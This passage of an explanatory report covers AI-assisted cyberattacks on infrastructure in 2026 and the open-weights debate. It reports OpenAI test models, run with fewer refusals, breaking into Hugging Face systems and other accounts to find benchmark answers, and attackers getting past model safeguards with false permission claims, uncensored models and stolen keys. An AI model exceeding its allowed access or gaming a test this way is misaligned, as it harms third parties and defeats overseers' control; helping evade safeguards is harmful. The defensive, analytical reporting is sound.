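| US federal agencies | Eight days after the PHP release, by official deadline | Checking and updating many systems |
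| Routers and phones | Often weeks or months | Makers and users both have to act |
| Devices their makers no longer support | Possibly never | Nobody supplies an update |

In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) describes updating more than 300 websites in 24 hours and credits an up-to-date list of the PHP version on each server. The account promotes the tool that kept the list, but the point is sound, because administrators can't fix servers they have forgotten about. Large hosting companies can protect thousands of customers in one operation. DreamHost, for example, announced that it had updated its whole network.

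The speed at which public bodies installed the PHP fixes is harder to judge. The US government gave federal agencies until 29 October, but a deadline is weak evidence of how many met it. An agency that runs many old systems would have more work to do than Deniz, who already knew where everything was.

The PHP project fully supported only the four newest versions. For three older ones, it published minimal fixes as source code, which server owners would have to build into their own copies. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions. Their owners may have needed to move the whole website to a newer version, which can take much longer than installing a fix.

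PHP also runs on equipment that few people think of as a web server. Adrian Sanabria, writing on Substack in the week after the release, cited a 12-year-old home router and a network storage device. Both have a settings page that the owner opens in a browser, and PHP may produce that page. The owner has to wait for the device's maker to include the new PHP in an update.

Industrial equipment tends to get fixes even later, because operators first have to stop it safely. Even monthly or quarterly updates can be ambitious, and many plants could not manage weekly ones. An untested fix could also cause the stoppage that an attacker wanted. Greig quotes John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo, who warned that attackers could search for industrial systems running PHP just as they had searched for firewalls.

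The best protection for systems like these is often to keep attackers from reaching them. Sanabria advised fixing public websites first and treating the other devices as low risk, as long as untrusted networks could not connect to them. A plant that keeps its controllers off the internet has more time to install a fix, whatever AI model an attacker uses.

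## Attacks on infrastructure in 2026 and the part AI software played

In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers. Earlier that summer, attackers had broken into government systems in Taiwan and into dozens of American water utilities. Attackers used AI for much of the work in some of the year's attacks and may not have used it at all in others. Investigators did not show that attackers had used AI to cause physical damage in any of the cases below, and could rarely tell whether they had used an open-weight model.

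### The warning about Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026, is a joint advisory from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) about a family of programmable logic controllers made by the German company Siemens. The agencies listed the main targets as critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

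The attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. They then used AI to write short programs that could read and change a controller's memory, and disguised these as ordinary monitoring software. The weaknesses were already public, and so was some of the code that the programs relied on. The AI's contribution was to turn this material into working programs. The agencies said this had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed, but gave no measurements to support the claim.

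The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and the development of new capabilities. The attackers had read and written data on controllers, possibly to test their methods or prepare for later attacks. The agencies thought the attackers probably intended to disrupt infrastructure eventually. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also distinguishes this activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

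The advisory does not name an AI model, so the model could have been open or closed. It also does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. They might have recovered the attackers' chat logs, heard from an AI company, or judged from the style of the code, which would be much weaker evidence. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, adds that the agencies did not say who the attackers were.

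Greig quotes Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, which tests the security of industrial systems: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Proctor called the activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects and said that the second half would require few resources. The first claim fits the advisory well, but the second is more doubtful because the agencies reported scripts that could communicate with a controller, not knowledge of how changing its settings would affect a particular plant.

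### What investigators know about the AI in other attacks

The table compares the Siemens campaign with four others that came to light in 2026.

| Targets | AI model | Harness | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers in the US | Not named | Not named | Reconnaissance and testing |
| Government systems in Taiwan | Not publicly identified | Built from open-source projects | 85 accounts compromised, more than 2,500 personnel records taken |
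| More than 460 targets of one hacker | Mainly DeepSeek, through the developer's own service | Open source | The AI's attacks failed, but manual ones succeeded |
| At least 14 companies | Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Code and Codex | Break-ins and stolen data |
| Water utilities in at least 12 US states | No evidence of AI | None known | Intrusions aimed at industrial controllers |

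The attack on Taiwan lasted four days in early July. The Israeli security company Dream recovered an archive of 1,395 files from the operation and published its findings on 12 August. According to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, the attackers' software ran 12 waves of attacks, with up to eight AI agents working at once, and mapped 21 connected government systems. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack the next day without blaming a particular state.

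CyberScoop reported that the hackers had used "open-source artificial intelligence models". According to Tenable, the operator combined two open-source agent projects. These are harnesses of a kind that can usually work with an open or a closed model, and Exploring ChatGPT treats the model as unknown. The use of open-source harnesses is therefore well supported, but the use of an open-weight model is only an inference. The attackers evidently did not need Claude Code's leaked source code.

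Accounts also differ on what happened to the energy companies. SecurityBrief Asia says the operation "moved into" at least seven of them and a nuclear safety agency. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* says only that the software scanned them for weaknesses, and Exploring ChatGPT likewise describes reconnaissance. Scanning seems the safer reading, because all the losses these accounts describe in detail were on government systems. SecureWorld's title also calls the attack fully autonomous, while Dream called it "near-autonomous".

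Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had unusually good evidence about the hacker with more than 460 targets because the AI agent had accidentally put the hacker's entire working folder online, including access keys, target lists and records of the agent's sessions. From these records, Unit 42 identified DeepSeek as the model that directed the automated attacks.

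DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, but this hacker sent requests to DeepSeek's own service, so the company could in principle have monitored the requests and closed the account. The case therefore shows that a model from an open-weight developer was useful to an attacker, but not that the attacker needed the weights.

The AI also achieved less than the hacker did by hand. In a session on 7 May, it chose products to attack, downloaded public attack code and searched for vulnerable installations. It found more than 25,000 installations of one product in China, sampled about 100, examined roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. All its attempts failed because the owners' settings, including login requirements, blocked them. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

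Unit 42 concluded that the automated attacks narrowly failed, since weaker settings would have let the AI in. This may be true of those targets, but an ordinary login page was still enough to stop the AI. Unit 42 also claimed that the AI did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems overstated for a search that examined about 40 systems.

The hacker had also tried American tools. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the hacker to choose a more permissive model. Closed models' safeguards did not prevent the campaign, but if Unit 42 is right, they may have made it less effective by pushing the hacker to a weaker model.

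Safeguards did much less to stop the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS recovered records from a server the hacker had used, so the hacker's use of closed models is well established. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), vague instructions were often enough for Claude to find exposed services, write exploit code and collect data. The records do not confirm that the hacker made any money.

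Of the victims in these four campaigns, only the water utilities run essential physical services, and their case shows the least sign of AI. Greig reports that the intrusions allegedly involved Iranian hackers. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, notes that there was no evidence of AI. Most of the utilities were small community systems whose controllers were open to the internet with default or weak passwords. The hackers would hardly have needed AI to get in, though they might have used it without leaving a trace.

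In an earlier joint advisory, US agencies said that similar attacks on exposed controllers had caused financial losses and interrupted operations since March, according to a report carried by Fixed Intel. The agencies blamed hackers linked to Iran. According to TechInformed, the advisory came out in April, and the agencies did not blame those hackers for the Siemens campaign.

### Why closed models appear so often

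In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described hacking operations that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used ordinary Claude models rather than Fable or Mythos. An earlier campaign, in September 2025, also used Claude. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about thirty organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

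Anthropic can only report on the models it runs. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied records that attackers had left on computers or accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that most of the models involved were closed. But this method is also more likely to find closed models, because Talos looked mainly for logs left by cloud-based AI tools. A careful group with a private copy of an open-weight model would be less likely to appear in either study. The public cases therefore show that attackers often use closed models, but they do not reliably show how many use open ones.

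The records suggest why attackers might stay with closed models. Talos found that claiming to own a system, or to have permission to test it, was often enough to get help. In one case, though, a model refused, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Even if attackers do most of their work with closed models, they can use an open-weight model for the few requests that a closed one refuses, and a count of the main model used in each attack would not include that use.

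Attackers can also get around a provider's controls by using stolen accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity of new customers would not prevent this, because the key belonged to a real customer. The provider would have to notice that the account was behaving differently.

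Anthropic concluded from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but Talos found that an attacker's existing skill still largely determined what they could achieve. One novice in the Talos study used AI to build a denial-of-service tool but could not fix it without the model. The novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, while the Mirai botnet controlled about 300 times as many devices at its peak.

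The difference may come partly from how the two organisations selected their cases. Anthropic chose the most notable misuse it had found and says these cases are not typical. Talos studied whatever it could recover, including projects that worked badly. AI can let beginners do things they previously could not, while helping experts even more. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Such a case shows how many targets one person can now try to attack, but the person's skill is harder to establish.

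In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". According to Uren's summary of the warning, AI makes attacks easier for less skilled people and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The 14 break-ins support the point about skill. The attacks on water utilities provide little evidence about how quickly new flaws are exploited, since many of the weaknesses were years old.

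Uren also takes the warning to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The summer's cases support the narrower conclusion that attackers of modest skill could get useful help from AI, often from closed models. Nobody showed that these attackers had the most capable models.

### Why breaking into a network is not the same as stopping a pump

To disrupt a waterworks, an attacker has to reach the industrial equipment, work out what each controller does, and make a change that affects the water. Safety systems and staff may still stop the change from doing much harm. Stealing personnel records takes fewer steps, because the attacker only has to break into an office network and copy the files.

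A controller's memory may contain unlabeled numbers, such as the level in a tank or the speed of a motor. The same change to one of these numbers might stop a pump in one plant and do nothing in another. This is probably why the attackers in the Siemens campaign spent time reading data, which the agencies said could help them understand their targets before trying to disrupt them.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that industrial systems had partly depended on obscurity for their security, because few people outside the industry understood them. He expects groups a step below the leading states to use AI agents to learn about these systems, and so to gain abilities that only those states used to have. This would weaken Murray and colleagues' judgement about who can sabotage infrastructure, though Hultquist was talking about organised groups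 rather than hobbyists.

An attacker can sometimes disrupt a plant without understanding how it works. Sabin (2026) explains in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service. Causing a specific effect, such as a blackout at a chosen time, is much harder than causing a disruption by accident, but an accidental disruption may still seriously affect people who lose their water supply.

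Anthropic reports that criminals who broke into an energy company said they could change the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but it does not report that they did so. If the claim was true, the criminals could control physical equipment through the company's computer systems. The effect on the power supply would depend on how many chargers they could reach and what protections those chargers had.

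### Tests on industrial systems

In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that researchers had tested Claude, a closed model, and found that it could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers used by water utilities and other industries.

In October, Frenos published a test of ten models, some open-weight. It gave each model information about possible targets and asked it to work out the steps to a particular aim. The full study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete plan. Sabin reports these success rates.

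| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

In Frenos's results, the best open-weight model scored far below the top three models but above three other frontier models. Refusals may explain some of this ranking, because a model that declines to plan an attack scores no better than one that cannot. Frenos did not name the models, so readers cannot calculate from these results how many months behind the open-weight ones were.

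The test covered only planning, and a plan can fail when carried out at a real plant. The success rate was 36%, and an attacker who does not understand the plant would struggle to tell which plans were wrong. This is a bigger obstacle than in browser hacking, because an attacker can try a browser exploit repeatedly on their own computer but has no private copy of a town's waterworks on which to check a plan.

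The results could also understate what the models can do. Harry Thomas, technology chief of Frenos, said a better harness might have improved their scores. AISI's simulated network attacks, discussed earlier, test execution as well as planning, and one closed model has completed a simulation that included industrial equipment. But a simulation cannot reproduce every machine or staff decision at a working plant.

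Some forecasts go far beyond what these tests showed. CBINEWS quotes Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI, who predicted that attackers would use autonomous AI to disable the safety systems of critical infrastructure. The summer's cases make such an attempt more plausible, but none came close to it.

### Old weaknesses and new software

The attackers who broke into Taiwan's government systems used AI to exploit basic mistakes. TechRadar reports that they found exposed services, faulty login checks and passwords based on employee numbers. The software also searched for previously unknown flaws, but none of its findings produced a confirmed exploit on the live systems. The hacker Unit 42 studied relied on flaws that others had already published, and the Siemens campaign used known flaws and weak passwords.

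Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed the water attacks on four or five decades of postponed maintenance. He said the attackers used controller flaws that had been public for years, which owners had ignored because they seemed minor and were hard to exploit. This differs slightly from the explanation that the controllers had default passwords, though each could be true of different utilities.

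How much AI helps an attacker depends on the weakness being exploited. If a controller still has its factory password, the attacker can look it up, and AI saves perhaps a few minutes. If the attacker has to write an unusual program to exploit an obscure flaw, AI may save weeks or make the attack possible for the first time. Owners who ranked flaws by how hard they were to exploit may therefore need to rank them again, because attackers could use a few dollars of computing to exploit flaws that were not worth an expert's time.

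Inglis worried more about models that are already widely available than about the newest ones. Researchers at the University of Toronto gave this view some support by building self-spreading software around a 2025 open-weight model and running it on a test network.

Reducing the number of exposed controllers can offset an increase in the number of capable attackers. As a rough guide, the number of opportunities for attack is

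*opportunities = groups able to attack × controllers they can reach*

Suppose 10 groups can attack a certain type of controller, and 1,000 controllers of that type are exposed. The table shows what happens if AI raises the number of groups to 50. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Groups | Exposed controllers | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| With AI | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
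| With AI, after owners take 80% offline | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| With AI, after owners take 95% offline | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

In this example, taking four out of five controllers offline cancels a fivefold increase in attackers. The real benefit could be smaller. Well-run companies would probably act first, so the controllers still online would belong to small utilities with few staff. Fifty groups looking for 200 targets might also attack each one more often, and attackers can reach some controllers through the owner's office network. But owners can reduce exposure without knowing which AI model an attacker has, or whether it is open or closed.

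### Protecting industrial systems

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA told operators to begin by listing their controllers and the computers that can program them. Many owners do not know that a controller is exposed, because a contractor may have connected it to the internet for remote maintenance. The agencies therefore asked owners to share the advisory with the contractors that maintain their equipment.

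The most important measure is to block direct access to controllers from the internet. Operators should also separate industrial equipment from office computers, so that one stolen password does not give an attacker access to both. If the office needs readings from the plant, a one-way connection can send them without letting commands back in.

Stronger access controls help if an attacker gets past this separation. Owners should set passwords on their controllers and turn on settings that prevent unauthorised changes. Staff and contractors who connect remotely should need a second proof of identity. The agencies also advised operators to turn off functions they do not use, since each one gives an attacker another possible way in.

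Operators should test security fixes and then install them as soon as they can. In a plant, a long time often passes between a fix's release and its installation, so operators have to protect the controllers by isolating them in the meantime.

Monitoring can reveal an attack before it causes damage. The agencies advised operators to look for connections from unfamiliar computers, activity at odd hours and changes that do not match planned work. They also recommended allowing only approved programs on the computers that engineers use to control the equipment, which would help against scripts disguised as monitoring software.

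An unscheduled change to a pump is suspicious no matter who wrote the program that made it. Looking for known malware is less dependable. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Attackers who only gather information are also harder to catch. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already gather information without necessarily setting off alarms.

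Operators also need to prepare for an attack that succeeds. A trusted copy of each controller's software can help staff find unauthorised changes and undo them. Proctor advises planning for the loss of a controller, including cases where the control room no longer shows what the equipment is really doing. Staff at a waterworks, for example, could practise checking tanks and running pumps by hand.

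Some of these measures, such as changing a default password, are cheap, but separating two networks may require new equipment and interrupt service. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money. The White House, AI companies and security organisations have started programmes to provide resources and lower costs. Small water systems probably have the most to gain, since they made up most of the victims in the summer's attacks and can least afford their own specialists.

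## Hugging Face's defence and the case for open weights

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the American company that hosts a vast public collection of AI models and datasets, tried to use closed models to work out what an intruder had done in its systems. The models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Supporters of open weights soon cited the case as a clear example of openness making people safer. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can switch off or filter, but it provides much less evidence about the risk of publishing the models that are best at hacking.

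### An attack by models under test

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It did not know which model the agent had used.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. The company had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test that Z.ai also used for GLM-5.3. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and run them without the filters customers normally face. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. They also got into four accounts on other services, according to an update of 28 July. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the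 unreleased model, which it could do because it held the weights.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. That meant sending a model large amounts of real attack code, and the commercial services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the analysis did not send any of the credentials in the log outside the company. It took hours instead of the usual days.

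### What one case can support

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and check it, before they need it. This seems right, because it is hard to apply for special access during an attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders only after the attack. If a company so well known in AI was outside the programme when it needed help, many hospitals and water utilities probably are too.

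The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure. Andrew Ng (2026), who founded DeepLearning.AI, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model had done the damage and an open one had provided the help that other closed models had not. But the attacking models were running without their usual safeguards, so the incident does not show how well those safeguards prevent misuse by customers, or what criminals do with open weights. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

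GLM-5.2's part in the defence was also fairly narrow. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, had already raised the alarm, and its staff closed the security holes and replaced the credentials. GLM-5.2 helped them understand the attack. Open-weight models are unusually strong at this kind of work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. It was far behind at writing exploits, with less than a third of Fable 5's score on ExploitBench. The incident therefore supports publishing a model with GLM-5.2's mix of skills, but does not show that defenders would have gained anything if the model had also been excellent at writing exploits.

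Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it employs people to run large models. A reader commenting on its statement asked whether smaller firms without such hardware were left "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines would be enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is true, somebody still has to set up the system and judge whether its account of the attack is correct.

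### Five benefits and the replies to them

The incident best demonstrates the benefit of private analysis. A provider of hosted models could promise not to keep a customer's data, but it may require storage for its most capable models, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Mythos-class traffic. The strongest objection is that a private copy protects data from the provider but doesn't make the model trustworthy. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) worries about Chinese models running commands on servers throughout the democracies. Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger models of their own, and thinks the danger of relying on Chinese ones dramatically outweighs the help that the American models would give attackers. Until then, cautious defenders can let a model read copies of their logs without giving it control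 of live systems.

Open weights also let researchers test a model without the developer's approval, as CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute could with Z.ai's models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes its models, adds that outsiders can inspect the choices made in training. A developer can allow such research without publishing the weights by giving researchers private access, as Anthropic did when AISI tested Mythos Preview, but the developer then decides who does the research and can end it.

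Thinking Machines accepts that misuse is a risk and that nobody can undo a release. It proposes releasing models in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The evidence has to cover both the model and how ready software's defenders are. The case for openness therefore depends on timing, because the same weights could be too dangerous to publish in April but acceptable in December.

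Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than closed ones. Axios put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of the closed models it rivalled. A small security team could check twice as much code for the same money, but it would benefit only if it could also repair the flaws it found. Suppose a team can repair ten flaws a month and already knows of twelve. If a tool finds fifty more, most of them will wait for repair, while an attacker with the same tool needs only one flaw that the team has not yet repaired. Anthropic's open-source figures from May, with 530 reports and 75 fixes, suggest that many maintainers have a similar backlog. Cheap models would help them more by writing and testing repairs than by finding more flaws.

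Open weights also offer independence from any one supplier. Interconnects argued in April that letting a single private company determine the security of international infrastructure was "not a tenable equilibrium". That company may not be free to decide for itself. Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June, and Lawfare cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed an Anthropic plan to give another 70 companies access to Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says the current restrictions are excessive and will probably harm security in the long run. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks preventing the concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America (2026).

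Open weights protect a defender best against suddenly losing access to a model, because nobody can withdraw a copy the defender has already downloaded. They give less protection against falling behind, because the copy doesn't improve and the defender depends on a handful of developers, many of them Chinese, to publish newer models. Customers who lose access to a closed model can also often switch to another, since several companies sell capable ones.

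The last benefit is access for people whom vetting programmes leave out. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said when it launched GLM-5.3 that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. antirez, who created the widely used database Redis, thinks that a lack of wide access to AI for finding bugs is itself a security problem.

The strongest reply is vetted access to closed models, which could give these defenders better models than they can download while leaving most criminals with worse ones. Vetted access programmes have also grown well beyond Project Glasswing's first list. In September, Sabin expected OpenAI to announce wider access for operators of critical infrastructure (*OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*, 2026). Hugging Face could have done its analysis with a closed model if a provider had approved it beforehand.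 But checking everyone who needs such tools would be a huge task, and a volunteer who maintains an important program under a pseudonym may not want to prove who they are.

### Does openness favour attack or defence?

Saxe gives several reasons to expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software, so they can check it before release. They are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so AI adds less to what they can do. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write convincing fraudulent messages for years without completely changing how criminals work.

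Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the organisation whose hacking tasks GLM-5.2 never refused, thinks this is overstated. According to The Next Web, his main reason is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He concludes that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

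Saxe and Papadatos are partly describing different defenders. The advantages Saxe describes belong mostly to large technology companies, which own the software and the computing power. A hospital owns neither and has to wait for its suppliers' fixes. Openness could therefore help defenders as a whole while leaving hospitals and small utilities worse off for months or years. The effect on a given organisation probably depends more on how quickly it can change its systems than on whether it can download the model.

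Saxe has also written about what attackers gain from open weights. In June, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* explained that when criminals used closed models, the provider kept records that could later expose their methods and targets. An open-weight model good enough for long tasks let them avoid this record-keeping. Saxe expected an underground market to grow around such models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. By October, some of this trade was in the open. The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert's (2026) podcast with Florian Brand, linked to companies selling access to models with their refusals removed.

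Saxe called GLM-5.2 an emergency in June and wrote on 1 July that "the sky is not falling". In both posts, though, Saxe assumes that attackers will get capable models whatever governments do, and wants defenders to adopt AI faster. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe adds that restrictions on models affect start-ups and independent researchers who might otherwise invent better defences. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that restriction achieves nothing, since it delayed the spread of exploit writing by some months.

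People also disagree about when to act. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander accepts that criminals will use open-weight models and that the damage may run to billions of dollars. He argues that because criminals attack all the time, society will see the harm growing and can respond. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was too late, so he thinks only that danger justifies limits in advance. His argument is persuasive as long as the harm from criminals grows gradually. A response after the damage can limit the next release, but it cannot recall the weights that caused the damage.

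antirez thinks critics are looking in the wrong place. Developers publish open models after testing them, and usually after similar closed models have been on sale for some time. A leak from a leading company would put a stronger model into circulation with no preparation at all, and it would take only one person with access and bad intentions. The argument shows that closed models carry a risk of their own, but open releases happen every few months, whereas no theft of a leading model's weights has been publicly confirmed.

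Many participants in this debate have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run them. Dario Amodei, who favours more caution, runs Anthropic, which sells closed models. Hugging Face's business is built around open ones. These interests are a reason to prefer claims that later events can test, though they don't make any of the participants wrong.

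### Lambert's changing position

Nathan Lambert has defended open models all year and has said publicly where he might be wrong. In April he described the alarm over Mythos Preview as the latest of several. People had called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both times the fear passed. He called the usual delay of 6 to 18 months before an open model matches a closed one "a total blessing" because it leaves time to prepare. He added that a national ban would only move the centre of open development to another country.

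He considered attacks on computer systems a more tangible threat than the earlier worries, and accepted that hacking might be the point at which publishing a stronger model became "morally grey". He also asked how much defenders could repair during a few months of private access. In July, AISI measured the delay he was counting on at only 4 to 7 months, which was near the bottom of his range or below it.

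In June, Lambert wrote in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) that open models had crossed a threshold he had been watching for. Saxe saw GLM-5.2 as an emergency. After OpenAI's test went wrong in July, Lambert wrote in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026) that the blame lay with incentives that push technology companies to keep growing through a transition full of new risks. The models involved were closed, so the incident gave him little reason to worry more about open ones.

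Lambert made his boldest claim in early October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. The model had reached roughly Mythos Preview's level, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

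The PHP emergency and a series of other serious flaws followed. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He regretted not defining "fine". He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought people would muddle through. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit did not change his mind, because he saw finding an exploit as only one step in an attack.

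Lambert thus revised his description of the burden more than his forecast. He still did not expect public infrastructure to fail, though he admitted that there was a fine line between such a failure and technology companies having to work much harder.

### The prediction in dispute

Lambert claimed that the people most worried about open weights had predicted that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure and do unprecedented harm, which events could disprove. Some of them had come close to saying this. He quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written only that the fallout from wider access "could be severe", which an autumn without major attacks would not disprove.

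Other forecasts are easier to compare with events, although none sets a number that would settle it.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe | June | Attackers will adopt agents that do much of the work, probably this year | Several attacks fit, but few involve an identified open-weight model |
| Healey | July | Flaws in widely used software may again cause the major incidents | PHP came close, but the flaws were hard to exploit |
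| OpenAI | August | Attacks using AI will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months | More reported attacks, but no reliable count |
| Lambert | October | Open-weight models will speed up existing trends without crippling infrastructure | No confirmed case of such a failure |

The second forecast comes from *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026). In January 2003, Healey was on the security team of an investment bank that disconnected from the internet for a week because a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer was disrupting networks worldwide. A similar disruption caused by a program built with an open-weight model would be strong evidence against Lambert's view. The one-day website closures in October, while the owners waited for the PHP fixes, were a much milder disruption.

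OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* named hospitals and water treatment plants among the organisations at risk. In the same month, Greg Brockman's *The Defender's Window* called the Hugging Face incident a preview of what a typical attacker would be able to do in the coming months. Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had already significantly increased the abilities available to malicious people.

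Lambert and the frontier developers therefore agree that attacks will increase, but disagree about how severe the result will be and how much of it publishing weights will cause. The evidence so far favours Lambert on severity. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 14 weeks by early December, and none of the year's confirmed attacks is known to have used an open-weight model to shut down an essential service. Neither side has strong evidence about how much publishing weights contributes to attacks. Saxe expected monitoring to keep attackers from relying heavily on closed models, but many of the known cases involve closed models, perhaps because their use leaves more records.

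The calm after August is also a poor guide to what would have happened if attackers had got Mythos Preview's weights on the day it was announced in April. By the time GLM-5.3 became available, some defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months, a head start they would not have had in April. But Lambert's rough estimate of Mythos Preview's running cost was about nine times what GLM-5.3 costs, so fewer groups could have used the weights. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which matters more.

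The dispute may continue if investigators cannot identify the models attackers use. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and a capable model to help analyse them, but still could not tell whether the attacking model was open or closed. It found out because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal group would not do.

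## Export controls and other laws on released models

Governments began restricting advanced models before anyone had good evidence about how much published weights contribute to attacks. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, which it could do because it still held the weights. Most laws on AI models also depend on a company being able to comply, so they are much more effective before a model's weights are published than afterwards.

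### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send an individual company a confidential letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Anthropic received such a letter.

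Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for Americans too.

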